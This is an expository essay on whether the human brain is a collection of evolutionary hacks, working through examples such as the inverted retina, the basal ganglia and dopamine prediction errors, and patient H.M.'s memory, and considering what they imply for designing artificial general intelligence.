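# Is the human brain a collection of evolutionary hacks, and what does that mean for building artificial general intelligence?

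## How evolution builds, and what would count as a hack

The human brain is a product of natural selection, and most of its large parts are far older than the human species. Early fish already had circuits that help to choose movements or respond to light, and later animals inherited modified versions of them. Human thinking depends on many such inherited subsystems working together. Some writers think the brain shows signs of having been built without a plan. In his book *Kluge* (2008), the psychologist Gary Marcus called the mind a kluge, an engineer's word for a clumsy contraption that does its job. Other researchers think similar anatomy solves hard problems well.

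The disagreement matters in practice because many engineers hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Definitions vary in which tasks they include and how well the system must do them. Engineers can ignore much of the brain's complexity if it is largely an accident of history, but if most of it is there for good reason, they may have to reproduce a great deal of it or at least find substitutes.

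A hack, or kluge, is a part that works but is clumsier than another design possible under the same physical limits, usually because of its history. This definition is stricter than everyday use. A part can be old and odd, and have first evolved for a quite different job, without being a hack. To call it one, someone has to show, or at least make plausible, that a better design was possible.

### Selection without foresight

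Natural selection works on a population whose members differ. Some differences are inherited, and some of those affect how many offspring an animal raises. Genes that increase that number become more common from one generation to the next. This process resembles a search through possible bodies and brains, but it lacks foresight, because selection spreads a change only if it already helps the animals that carry it. A change that would become useful after three further changes, and does harm until then, tends to die out.

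Engineers start with a problem, think of mechanisms that might solve it and test them. In *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement*, the neuroscientist Paul Cisek (2019) points out that evolution starts instead with variations in how animals develop. Selection then favours whichever variations happen to deal with something that used to be a problem. Because each innovation must first be possible in the ancestral animal, Cisek concludes that most of the sensible mechanisms for a given job never arose for selection to act on.

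An invented example shows how this can trap a species. Suppose an animal's cells communicate using a signal molecule and a receptor that the molecule fits. Separate genes control the molecule and the receptor, and each comes in an old and a new version. The table gives the average number of young an animal raises with each combination of versions. Every young animal has two parents, so an average of 2.0 keeps the population steady.

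| Signal molecule | Receptor | Young raised |
|---|---|---|
| old | old | 2.0 |
| new | old | 1.2 |
| old | new | 1.4 |
| new | new | 2.4 |

The new pair is the best design. An animal with both new parts raises 2.4 young, 20 percent more than one with the old pair. But a mutant with only the new signal raises 1.2 young and a mutant with only the new receptor raises 1.4, because the signal molecule fits the receptor badly in both. Selection removes them. If each mutation occurs independently in one birth in a million, both occur together in one birth in a trillion. That animal then has to mate with an ordinary one, and each of its young takes each gene from one parent or the other at random, so only a quarter inherit both new versions. On average it leaves 0.6 successors like itself (a quarter of 2.4), and the new pair dwindles away. The odds are less bad if the two genes sit close together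 on a chromosome, because such genes tend to be inherited together. A designer who can read the whole table can change both parts at once.

The old pair is a local optimum. Every small change makes it worse, although a quite different design would be better. Real populations sometimes escape local optima. In a small population, a mildly harmful change can spread by chance. One mutation may alter both parts, or a gene may duplicate, so that one copy keeps doing the old job while the other changes. The table illustrates the kind of change that is hard to achieve by selection, but it doesn't prove that any particular organ is stuck.

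The growth of the embryo is another, more physical reason evolution gets stuck. In *Neuroscience needs evolution*, the neuroscientists Cisek and Hayden (2022) write that a genome works more like a recipe for the brain than a blueprint. It sets out a long series of steps, and a mutation that alters an early step will usually upset the conditions that later steps depend on. New variations therefore tend to succeed when they add a stage at the end of development, duplicate a system whose copies then specialise differently, or drop a whole chain of steps. Evolution can only modify what already exists and develops, so earlier steps limit later ones, which is called path dependence.

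*Evolution and Tinkering*, by the French biologist François Jacob (1977), gave this way of building its best-known name. Jacob objected to comparing natural selection with an engineer, because engineers work to a plan and need not start from an older product. In a later version of the argument, he observed that the electric bulb does not derive from the candle, nor the jet engine from the internal combustion engine. He instead compared evolution with a tinkerer, who has no long-term project and makes something workable from whatever is to hand, often by giving old materials a use that nobody foresaw. He thought the engineering comparison left out the history of complex adaptations, though he did not deny that selection shapes them.

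Exaptation is the use of a trait for something other than what it was first selected for. Mastrogiorgio, Felin and colleagues (2022), in *More Thumbs Than Rules*, give the usual example of feathers, which first kept animals warm and later helped them fly. They also cite the joints between the skull bones of young mammals, which began as a by-product of growth and later made birth easier. Exaptation is one way around the dip in the table. If the new receptor happened to be good at detecting some unrelated molecule, animals with the old signal and the new receptor might raise 2.1 young instead of 1.4. The receptor would spread for that reason alone, and once it was common, the new signal would be an advantage as soon as it appeared.

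Mastrogiorgio and colleagues use such cases to warn that a trait's present usefulness does not show why it arose. Many arguments about hacks make the reverse mistake of inferring how well a part works today from its awkward origin.

### Why the brain is not a stack of layers

It is easy to hear "tinkering with old parts" and imagine new parts piled on top of old ones. A popular picture of the human brain, which the neuroscientist Paul MacLean promoted as the "triune brain", does just this. It puts a reptile's brain at the core, in charge of instinct, wraps an emotional brain from the early mammals around it, and adds a rational neocortex on the outside. (The neocortex is the folded sheet that makes up most of the surface of the human brain.)

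Living reptiles and mammals are separate branches from a common ancestor, and both have kept evolving since they split. People therefore do not descend from lizards.

The anatomy does not fit the layered picture either. Cisek and Hayden describe work by Shreyas Suryanarayana, Brita Robertson and Sten Grillner on the lamprey, a jawless fish whose lineage split from ours about half a billion years ago, long before reptiles existed. The lamprey already has basal ganglia, a group of forebrain structures that take part in choosing actions. It also has areas for smell, touch and sight in its pallium, the roof of the forebrain, and the three researchers propose that these share an origin with areas of the mammalian cortex. If they are right, the ancestors of reptiles already had a version of the supposedly late outer layer. The forebrain did evolve at some point, but much earlier than the layered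 picture allows. The amphioxus, a small filter-feeding relative of the vertebrates whose line branched off more than 600 million years ago, has only a vague precursor of the forebrain's front part.

Cisek offers a better account than a stack of layers. He argues that any two distinct subsystems in a modern brain must have differentiated from something that was once a single whole, much as a small firm grows by dividing one clerk's job between an accounts department and a sales department. The old regions changed too, within limits set by their history. A brain whose parts differentiated together need not have clean boundaries between them, so an engineer may not be able to copy only the rational parts, as they could if those parts formed a separate layer on top of a reptilian brain.

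### Yudkowsky's argument about parts and wholes

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this view of evolution to the design of AI in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002, published in print in 2007). He describes human intelligence as a "supersystem" of many subsystems that depend on one another, some of them specialised for purely internal jobs, and rejects the idea that intelligence comes from one simple principle. He compares the subsystems to organs. The heart supplies oxygen to the rest of the body rather than running down prey itself, and a person without one stops functioning altogether instead of just hunting more slowly.

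Natural selection has no foresight, so it builds complex machinery piece by piece, and each new piece relies on pieces that nearly every member of the species already has. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a simplified eye whose retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve each depend on one gene. If each gene occurs independently in 20 percent of the population, only 1 animal in 3,125 has a complete eye. An animal with the lens gene has the other four only one time in 625, so the gene almost never helps its owner. If the other four genes are universal, however, every animal with the lens gene has a complete eye, and the gene spreads. Real eyes could begin with fewer parts, since a light-sensitive patch is useful without a lens. Because complex machinery evolves this way, Yudkowsky argues, people share almost all of their mental machinery, and AI researchers should study what people share rather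 than what makes one person a little smarter than another.

All this gives a human designer an advantage. Evolution, Yudkowsky writes, "often finds good ways, but rarely the best ways". A human designer can upgrade several components together, or build one now because a later one will need it. Evolution "never refactors its code", meaning it never reorganises the code's structure while keeping its function the same. His example is the genetic code, in which 64 three-letter "codons" stand for only 20 amino acids plus a stop signal. Reassigning a spare codon to a new amino acid would garble proteins throughout the organism unless millions of other changes happened at the same time. This redundancy does some good, since many copying errors change a letter without changing the amino acid, so Yudkowsky is a little hasty in calling the existing scheme inefficient.

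He also expects the older systems to be well tuned in themselves, with the flaws lying in how poorly they fit the newer uses people put them to. Deliberate reasoning is recent, and the older systems evolved for a very long time without it, so they have had little opportunity to adapt to it. Some of his wording relies on the layered picture (deliberation is "the last layer of icing on the cake"), but this expectation requires only that deliberate reasoning be newer than the other systems.

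The paper qualifies its case for starting afresh with a warning about simplification. If the brain's parts depend on one another, removing one may unexpectedly disable others. Yudkowsky thinks human designers will inevitably simplify the brain's design, and wants them to do it with "a healthy dose of anxiety". For example, one patch of cortex seems to specialise in recognising faces, which an early AI with no social life would appear not to need. But Yudkowsky cites a suggestion, based on patients who had lost several abilities together, that the same tissue also helps people acquire other kinds of very fine visual expertise. A designer who left out the face recogniser might lose that ability too.

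His larger example is the senses. Early AI researchers tried to build reasoning machines with no equivalent of sight or hearing, and he grants that this was not a silly thing to try. Human thought makes heavy use of sensory circuits, but perhaps only because those circuits were already there when thought began to evolve. He thinks the attempt failed, but concedes that "we tried it and it didn't work" is far too general an argument, since it would count equally against intelligence without face recognition or without two legs. He faults the researchers for assuming that the senses were irrelevant instead of asking what role they play in thinking and whether something simpler could fill it.

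The argument's weak spot is that interdependence alone cannot show which parts a designer has to worry about. If any component might be essential to the others, the warning applies to all of them equally. Yudkowsky fills this gap with his own theory of how the mind is organised, and with expectations about AI design that later systems have tested. Without that theory, one has to examine each part separately.

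### The inverted retina

The vertebrate eye is the standard example of clumsy evolution. It is relevant to the brain because the retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye, is an outgrowth of the forebrain. Its photoreceptors, the rods and cones that detect light, lie at the very back of the sheet and face away from the lens, so light has to cross several layers of nerve cells to reach them. The fibres that carry the signal to the brain start at the front of the retina and must pass back through it to leave the eye. There is no room for photoreceptors where the fibres pass through, so each eye has a blind spot. The biologist Nathan Lents popularised the view that this is a flawed design in his book *Human Errors*. He stands by it in *Is nocturnal eye shine an adaptation for the backwards retina* (2023), and credits Richard Dawkins with making the argument famous.

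Cisek and Hayden attribute the orientation of the photoreceptors entirely to history and say it has no adaptive reason. In remote ancestors, the light-sensitive cells sat on the neural plate, the flat sheet of tissue from which the nervous system forms, and pointed outward. In the chordates, the group to which vertebrates belong, the sheet rolled up into a tube, leaving the cells pointing into the hollow middle. This did no harm at the time, because the animals were almost completely transparent and used light only to set their daily rhythms and to escape from the occasional shadow. Later, the front of the tube bulged out sideways to form a pair of eyes, the bulges folded into cups, and a lens formed over the opening. By then, turning the photoreceptors round would have wrecked the developmental steps that lay down the visual circuits, so it was much easier to keep the layers in front of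 them transparent.

The details are not settled. Oomens (2024), in *A possible origin of the inverted vertebrate retina revealed by physical modeling*, argues that earlier accounts never explain why the photoreceptors face away from the light. In his model, a light-sensitive patch bulged outward into a transparent ball, so that light entering at the front struck the receptors on the far side from behind. Kafetzis, Bok and colleagues propose a third account in *A median eye origin of the vertebrate retina explains its unique circuitry*. They suggest that a burrowing ancestor lost its paired side eyes but kept one in the middle of its head, and that both the modern retinas and the pineal gland, which helps to regulate sleep, descend from that eye. Scientific Frontline's *One‑eyed creature gave rise to our modern eyes* (2026) dates the ancestral eye to 600 million years ago. Karthik Shekhar,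 a computational biologist at Berkeley who took no part in the work, called the idea compelling but said it was not yet settled. In all three accounts, selection produced the modern eye by modifying a simpler one.

*Space-saving advantage of an inverted retina* (2009) defends the design but accepts that the tissue in front of the photoreceptors scatters some light, which dims and blurs the image. The fovea is good evidence that this matters. Vision is sharpest in this small pit in the retina, which people use for reading and other fine work. As Kolb, Nelson and colleagues describe, the overlying neurons are missing there and light falls directly on the cones.

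The defenders have several replies. The physicist Erez Ribak and his student Amichai Labin describe an optical one in SPIE's *Light propagation explains our inverted retina*. Müller cells are funnel-shaped support cells that run through the retina from front to back, and they bend light more strongly than the tissue around them, as the core of an optical fibre does. Ribak and Labin simulated light passing at various angles and wavelengths through a three-dimensional array of these cells, set in a slightly scattering background. In the simulation, light from the centre of the pupil entered the Müller cells and travelled straight to the cones, with very little leaking into neighbouring cells. Stray light from the side stayed outside the Müller cells, where the more sensitive rods could pick it up. Colour made little difference, which is useful because the eye's lens focuses blue light about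 a quarter of a millimetre in front of red.

Ribak and Labin found that the light guides in the human retina make the obstruction much less damaging than it looks. They also say that the retina developed its inverted shape to sharpen vision, but their model does not support that, because they did not simulate a retina with the photoreceptors in front and compare it with the inverted one.

Chemistry provides a better argument for the layout. Photoreceptors use up a light-absorbing molecule, retinal, which the pigment epithelium behind them has to replenish. Kolb, in *How the Retina Works*, explains their position by the need to touch that layer. The pigment epithelium also recycles worn-out material from the photoreceptors, whose light-catching ends renew themselves completely every 10 days, according to *Macular Pigment and Its Contribution to Vision*. Because the layer is dark, it could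 hardly sit in front without blocking light. Given photoreceptors of this kind with this supply system, their sensitive ends more or less have to point backwards. The inverted layout also saves space, because the neurons in front occupy room inside the eyeball that an eye needs anyway for focusing. *Space-saving advantage of an inverted retina* rates the layout as superior in this respect, especially in small eyes, so a small fish benefits more than a human does.

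Critics usually answer by pointing to the octopus, whose photoreceptors face the light and whose eye has no blind spot. But its eye differs from ours in other ways too. *The Eye of the Common Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)* describes a retina that consists mainly of photoreceptors, of a different cell type from ours, whose fibres run directly to large optic lobes in the brain. Those lobes process the signals, whereas vertebrates do much of this processing inside the retina, which is why so much tissue lies between the light and their photoreceptors. The octopus shows that a good eye can have photoreceptors that face the light, but not whether a vertebrate would see any better with its retinal layers reversed.

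Baden and Nilsson, the two biologists who have taken the defence of the inverted retina furthest, argue in *Is our retina really upside down?* that the design offers many benefits that evolution might never have exploited had the retina started the other way round. That is compatible with an accidental start, so they concede more to history than their title suggests. Lents, who takes the opposing side, grants that vertebrate eyes are in many ways more advanced than those of octopuses and squid. Much of the disagreement comes from treating why the retina is inverted and how well it works as one question.

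The evidence so far clearly shows that the inverted retina is a product of path dependence, but not that it is a hack. Whether it counts as one depends on which constraints we treat as fixed. If we take the vertebrate photoreceptor and its chemistry as given, the layout looks sensible and may even be the best available. A designer constrained only by physics could choose other cells, run the fibres out behind them and eliminate the blind spot, but nobody has shown whether that eye would see better for its size and energy use. It would also have to meet other demands, such as oxygen supply, which *Retinal oxygen supply shaped the functional evolution of the vertebrate eye* identifies as a probable limit on the eyes of early vertebrates.

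### Three questions for every case

The retina argument became muddled because people answered one question with evidence that belonged to another. For any part of the brain, it helps to keep three apart:

1. Where did the part come from? Fossils, embryos and comparisons between species can answer this, and the answer establishes path dependence or exaptation. It does not establish clumsiness.
2. Was a better part reachable under the same limits? This is the test for a hack. It calls for a comparison with a specific alternative at a similar cost in space, energy and materials, and the answer may change with what one agrees to hold fixed.
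3. Does general intelligence need the part itself, only its function, or neither?

For the retina, the third question is the easiest to answer. People who have been blind from birth reason, plan and talk as well as anyone, so general intelligence does not need a retina. It is harder to say whether it needs some other sense that does similar work. Blind people still hear and touch, and Yudkowsky would count those as sensory systems that their thinking is built on.

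The answer to the second question does not determine the answer to the third. An efficient organ may be irrelevant to an AGI, as the heart presumably is, while a clumsy one may do a job that every general intelligence needs done. An engineer who left it out for being clumsy would then need another way to do that job.

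## Choosing actions: the basal ganglia and dopamine

An animal that can do more than one thing has to choose what to do next, and so would a general-purpose AI. In vertebrates, much of this choice depends on the basal ganglia, a group of forebrain structures found in both people and lampreys. Nearby cells supply them with dopamine, a signalling chemical that also helps animals learn which actions lead to reward. The circuit is a good test of whether the brain is a collection of evolutionary hacks because researchers know a lot about both its evolution and its mathematics.

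### How the circuit releases an action

*The Basal Ganglia Downstream Control of Action* (Frost-Nylén, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the basal ganglia control movement. Circuits in the midbrain, brainstem and spinal cord can already produce movements such as walking or a quick shift of the eyes. The output neurons of the basal ganglia hold these circuits back by firing steadily, even when the animal is at rest. An action can start when other cells silence the output neurons that were restraining it.

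Those other cells are in the striatum, the large input structure of the basal ganglia. It receives signals from the cortex and from the thalamus, which relays information from the senses. Frost-Nylén and colleagues treat the cortical signal as a "proposal" to make a movement. Striatal neurons are hard to excite, so a proposal may fail unless other inputs support it. About 95 percent of these neurons send inhibitory signals out of the striatum along two routes.

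In the direct pathway, a striatal neuron inhibits the output neurons, which releases the movement. In the indirect pathway, a striatal neuron inhibits intermediate cells that normally inhibit the output neurons, so the output neurons fire more and suppress the movement more strongly. Dopamine excites the cells of the direct pathway and inhibits those of the indirect pathway, so a burst of dopamine favours action through both pathways. In one experiment, researchers used light to activate direct-pathway neurons in the part of a mouse's striatum that controls the tongue, and the mouse promptly licked.

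Starting a movement by inhibiting an inhibitor may have advantages. Frost-Nylén and colleagues suggest that constant restraint prevents unintended movements. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, proposed that the structures evolved as a central switch for settling conflicts between systems that need the same muscles or mental resources. One advantage of a central switch is that it needs fewer connections. If ten systems each had to inhibit the other nine, they would need 90 connections, and an eleventh system would add 20. With one connection to a central switch and one back, ten systems need only 20, and an eleventh adds two.

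The real circuit is less centralised than that. Frost-Nylén and colleagues report that striatal neurons inhibit one another only within about 150 micrometres, roughly the size of the area for one limb in a mouse. Areas for different parts of the body therefore can't compete much inside the striatum. That is often convenient, since people can walk and chew at the same time, but some actions conflict, such as turning left and turning right.

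Cisek (2022), in *Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates*, places the basal ganglia within a larger system of layered control. He describes behaviour as a set of feedback loops that keep an animal in a desirable state. When food is present, a hungry animal eats, which reduces both its hunger and the food. If the food runs out while the animal is still hungry, it searches elsewhere. A threat triggers escape and suppresses both eating and searching. As animals evolved more kinds of action, these loops multiplied and specialised, and they now compete at several levels of the brain.

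The levels differ in how they choose. When a fish approaches prey, circuits in its midbrain have to pick one target, because aiming between two worms would catch neither. When it flees, related circuits average the directions of several obstacles to find a clear route. Cisek calls his evolutionary sequence hypothetical, but this difference matters to anyone who hopes to copy the brain's decision-making as one component.

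### The same circuit in the lamprey

The basal ganglia are very old, whether or not they are a hack. Sten Grillner's group at the Karolinska Institute has compared them in lampreys and mammals, whose lines separated about 560 million years ago. Grillner, Robertson and Stephenson-Jones (2013), in *The evolutionary origin of the vertebrate basal ganglia*, concluded that the basal ganglia and their function have lasted since then. Suryanarayana, Robertson and Grillner (2022) review the evidence in *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution*.

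The basal ganglia of lampreys and mammals are similar in their circuits and cells as well as their anatomy. Lampreys have both the direct and the indirect pathway, and the cells of each pathway have the same type of dopamine receptor and the same small signalling molecule as their mammalian counterparts. In both groups, the same kind of potassium channel keeps striatal cells quiet at rest, while the output cells fire steadily. The dopamine cells also have almost the same inputs and targets. Electrically stimulating a motor area in the lamprey's pallium made the animal move its eyes, mouth or trunk, or begin to swim.

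Two lineages might evolve one or two of these features independently. The whole combination is much less likely to have evolved twice, so their common ancestor probably already had the circuit. Much of the evidence comes from one research group, although the comparison uses several kinds of measurement.

The basal ganglia of lampreys and mammals do not match completely. *The Dopamine D2 Receptor Gene in Lamprey, Its Expression in the Striatum* (2012) notes that two parts that are separate in mammals are intermingled in lampreys and birds. Rodents also have cells that can stop an ongoing movement, and nobody knows whether lampreys have them. A larger difference, according to *Circuits regulating pleasure and happiness* (2015), is that the lamprey's basal ganglia send their commands mainly to the brainstem, whereas those of mammals send them mainly through the thalamus to the cortex. The old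 circuit took on new functions as the cortex grew.

Frost-Nylén and colleagues infer from the circuit's long survival that it has presumably served vertebrates well. It must have worked well enough to survive, but path dependence could have preserved it even if a better arrangement existed.

Insects provide a more independent test. Their central complex, a brain structure, also uses dopamine and helps select and maintain behaviour. *Evolutionarily conserved mechanisms* (2015) lists many similarities between it and the basal ganglia, and speculates that both descend from circuits in the last common ancestor of insects and vertebrates. If so, the design is even older than the lamprey evidence suggests. If the two structures evolved separately, their similarity would be better evidence that the design is good.

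### What the loss of dopamine does

Parkinson's disease shows how much can depend on one small part of the brain. It kills dopamine cells in the substantia nigra, a structure in the midbrain. Patients become slow and stiff, often tremble, and may find it hard to start walking.

The two pathways help explain why. Without dopamine, the direct pathway receives less excitation and the indirect pathway is less inhibited. Both changes make the output neurons suppress movement more strongly, so a patient can struggle to move even when the motor cortex and muscles work reasonably well.

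Lampreys show much the same effect. *The Dopaminergic Control of Movement* (2021) describes experiments with MPTP, a poison that depletes dopamine. The treated lampreys moved much less, became rigid and reacted more slowly.

Many people with Parkinson's also think more slowly and have trouble planning or switching between tasks. This fits the anatomy, since parts of the striatum receive input from cortical areas involved in thought and emotion rather than movement. But the disease damages other cells too, so dopamine loss may not explain every mental symptom. Lamprey experiments can't settle whether it does, because they measure swimming, not planning.

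This is the sort of interdependence that Yudkowsky warned designers about, since the basal ganglia could easily pass for a mere movement controller.

### Learning from errors in prediction

A simple experiment on rats helps explain dopamine's role in learning. If a light always comes before food, a rat learns that the light predicts food. If the experimenter then adds a sound to the light and keeps giving the food, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. The light already predicts the food, so the sound adds no information. Psychologists call this blocking, and it suggests that animals learn from surprises rather than from every pairing of two events.

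Computer scientists have a formula for surprises of this kind:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the learner's previous situation and s′ is its current one. V(s) is the total future reward it expected from s, r is the reward it has just received, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The result, δ, is the reward prediction error, which is positive when things turn out better than expected. After each step, the learner adds a fraction of δ to V(s) to make its next prediction more accurate. This method is called temporal difference learning, and Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced it into psychology and biology in the early 1980s.

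Suppose a light comes on and, after a short pause, a monkey receives juice worth 1. For simplicity, γ is 1 and the learner corrects half of each error. All values start at zero. The light comes at unpredictable times, so the value of the moment before it stays at zero. The table gives δ at each point in a trial.

| Trial | When the light comes on | When the pause begins | When the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
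| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Then one trial without juice | 1 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial the juice is unexpected, so δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of the pause rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the pause already predicts juice, so reaching it produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, which raises the value of the light to 0.25 before any juice arrives. The juice now causes an error of 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. With more trials, the positive error moves back to the light, the earliest sign that juice is coming. If the juice then fails to appear, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

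Recordings from monkeys follow this pattern closely. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviews experiments that recorded single dopamine neurons while monkeys learned to touch a lever after a light came on. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst after the monkey received juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the time when the juice should have come. The drop came more than a second after the light, with no other signal to mark the moment.

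In a further experiment, only the timing changed, and the neurons fired again when the juice came half a second earlier or later than usual. Puffs of air on the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not cause such bursts, so the neurons were not simply responding to anything noticeable.

The error can change behaviour by altering connections in the striatum. According to Frost-Nylén and colleagues, dopamine can strengthen connections from the cortex to direct-pathway neurons that were active during a task. It has the opposite effect on the indirect pathway. An action that turned out better than expected therefore becomes easier to release next time.

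### A range of predictions

The formula above learns an average, which leaves out useful information. Suppose that a light leads to 2 drops of juice half the time and 10 drops the other half. A standard learner settles on a prediction of 6, as it would if the light always led to 6 drops. A second learner that gives positive errors three times the weight of negative ones settles on 8, where a negative error of 6 drops balances a positive error of 2 drops that counts three times as much. A third learner with the reverse weighting settles on 4. The differences between the three predictions show that the reward varies.

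AI researchers developed this approach, distributional reinforcement learning, to improve programs that learn from rewards. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) then looked for it in the brain. The team, from Harvard and the AI company DeepMind, used recordings of dopamine neurons in mice. The mice received one of seven amounts of water, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, without knowing which to expect.

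Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020) describe the analysis in *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*. For each neuron, the team found the amount of water that left its firing rate unchanged, which can be read as the amount the neuron "expected". These amounts differed between neurons by more than recording noise could explain. Neurons that gave more weight to positive errors also had higher expected amounts, as the theory predicts. The team also reconstructed the range of rewards from the firing rates alone and came close to the true one. This result is less independent than the others because the reconstruction assumed the distributional theory was correct.

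*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports a similar spread of predictions among neurons in the primate anterior cingulate cortex, part of the frontal lobe. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* (2022) points out that the mouse results do not show why different dopamine cells weight errors differently, and proposes a possible mechanism.

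*Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, a 2025 modelling paper, includes both pathways. Direct-pathway neurons learn mostly from positive errors and indirect-pathway neurons mostly from negative ones, so the first group could end up with high estimates and the second with low ones. The model also lets learned values fade. If the value of the pause in the table lost 10 percent between trials, it would settle at about 0.82, and the juice would always be a little surprising. Different rates of fading might explain why dopamine behaves differently across the striatum. The simulations show that this mechanism could produce the patterns, but not that it does so in the brain.

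### Is dopamine only a teaching signal?

A rival account, incentive salience, holds that dopamine mainly affects how strongly an animal acts on values it has already learned. If so, raising dopamine after learning is complete should make the animal work harder for a known reward at once, whereas if dopamine only drives learning, the animal's behaviour should change only as it learns from further trials. *Putting desire on a budget* (2012) argues for combining the two accounts within a temporal difference model.

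Anatomical evidence supports some immediate effect of dopamine on movement. Suryanarayana and colleagues describe individual dopamine neurons with one branch to the striatum and another to movement centres further down. A burst from these neurons can prepare the movement centres to act before the striatum has had time to influence them.

Cisek proposes that dopamine had an older role in early chordates, where its level tracked how much food the animal was taking in. A high level kept the animal feeding where it was, and a low level sent it to search elsewhere. Vertebrates later added brief rises and falls that could reinforce particular actions. If he is right, the teaching signal is an exaptation.

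Using dopamine for both motivation and learning looks like a plausible hack. A designer might prefer two signals, so that losing one would leave the other intact. But a shared signal may save cells and keep learning coordinated with action, and none of these studies compares it with a two-signal brain that uses similar resources.

The learning theory also doesn't explain how the brain keeps time. To register missing juice at the moment it was due, a brain must track the time since the light. Schultz and colleagues gave their model a separate internal marker for every time step, and admitted that almost nothing was known about how real brains track this time. The recordings are good evidence that many dopamine neurons signal prediction errors, but weaker evidence that the brain computes those errors the way the model does.

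### Where the rewards come from

Temporal difference learning runs on an ordinary computer, without a striatum or dopamine. Schultz and colleagues note that data on how animals learn inspired the method, but its inventors didn't copy the brain circuit. Engineers developed the distributional version before neuroscientists found signs of it in dopamine cells. Evidently, an inherited part of the brain can carry out a general principle that works just as well without the anatomy. Reinforcement learning is now a standard way to train AI systems.

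However, the formula takes r as given. In an engineered system, the designers decide what counts as a reward, such as points in a game. An animal has to inherit at least some of its rewards, because it can't learn from experience that food is good unless something in its brain already responds to food as good. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone have stressed that the brain has many such specific signals, and that a general learning rule does not supply them.

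Bennett (2021), in *Five Breakthroughs*, hypothesizes that neurons in the hypothalamus, which helps regulate hunger and other bodily needs, came to control dopamine directly, so that good events raised it and bad events lowered it. The basal ganglia then learned to predict the rises and cancel the expected ones, leaving a prediction error. On this account, the newer learning system never replaced the older, inborn signals from the hypothalamus because it needed them to learn.

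A single number for reward would not be enough either. Schultz and colleagues warn that an animal guided only by one overall error signal might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. Other structures probably have to tell rewards apart and relate them to the animal's needs.

People who otherwise expect the brain to be simple accept much of this. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people learn all their significant mental skills with general-purpose machinery. But it treats the reward system as innate and calls the learning and reward machinery "somewhat complicated".

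So the formula covers less of the problem than its success might suggest, but an AGI may not need the brain's list of rewards. Thirst and the taste of salt serve a body that an AI wouldn't have. Other inborn signals are harder to dismiss as irrelevant to an AI. For example, dopamine neurons respond to new things the first few times they appear, which may push a young animal to explore before it knows what exploring is good for.

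## Human memory

The dopamine system learns from rewards over many trials, but people can also remember a single event, such as a wedding. Much of what researchers know about the difference comes from one American patient, known as H.M. By his twenties, epilepsy had left him unable to work. In 1953, when he was 27, the neurosurgeon William Scoville tried to stop the seizures by removing tissue from both sides of his brain. The operation controlled the epilepsy but left H.M. almost unable to form new memories of facts and events.

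### What H.M. lost and kept

According to *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience* (Squire, 2009), Scoville operated on H.M.'s medial temporal lobes, the inner parts of the lobes at the sides of the brain. He removed much of the hippocampus, a curved structure deep inside them, along with the neighbouring amygdala and some of the cortex around both. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* reports that roughly the back half of the main body of the hippocampus partly survived, but nobody determined whether it still worked.

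Afterwards H.M. forgot daily events almost as fast as they happened. Yet he could hold a conversation and repeat six or seven digits. He once kept a three-digit number in mind for 15 minutes by constantly rehearsing it, but forgot the whole episode when his attention shifted. Brenda Milner, the psychologist who first studied him, recalls in an abstract published by AAAS (2013) that his IQ rose, perhaps because he had fewer seizures.

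He also kept many of his old memories. In one test, he recognised people who became famous before his operation at least as well as others his age did, but did badly with people who became famous later. The missing tissue therefore can't have been the permanent store. Squire gives the usual interpretation that the medial temporal lobe helps to form a memory and maintain it for a time, while slow changes in the neocortex make the memory independent of it. Researchers still dispute whether this applies to detailed memories of particular events.

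The most surprising result came from a drawing task. Milner asked H.M. to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand and the star only in a mirror. H.M. improved over ten trials and kept the skill across three days, but at the end he did not remember ever having done the task.

Squire and others now distinguish declarative memory, the conscious knowledge of facts and events that H.M. lost, from several nondeclarative kinds, including skills, habits and simple conditioning. These depend on other structures, such as the basal ganglia and the cerebellum. The distinction also explained why monkeys given Scoville's operation could still learn some tasks that H.M. could not. The monkeys learned which object to choose as a habit, over hundreds of trials, and this kind of learning depends on the basal ganglia.

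H.M. could still form some new memories. He learned the layout of a house he moved into five years after the operation well enough to draw its floor plan, presumably because he walked through its rooms every day for years.

### Seven systems of different ages

Elisabeth Murray, Steven Wise and Kim Graham divide memory by its evolutionary history instead. Cisek and Hayden summarise their proposal, which gives people seven memory systems:

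- reinforcement memory, for what leads to reward
- navigation memory, for places and routes
- biased competition memory, for settling conflicts between other systems
- manual foraging memory, for finding and handling food
- feature memory, for what things look and sound like
- goal memory, for aims and what came of them
- social subjective memory, for oneself and other people

Reinforcement memory is the oldest kind of memory and arose along with the control of movement. The evidence for reinforcement memory includes the dopamine recordings and the lamprey's basal ganglia. Social subjective memory is the youngest kind and evolved in the human lineage within the past 5 million years.

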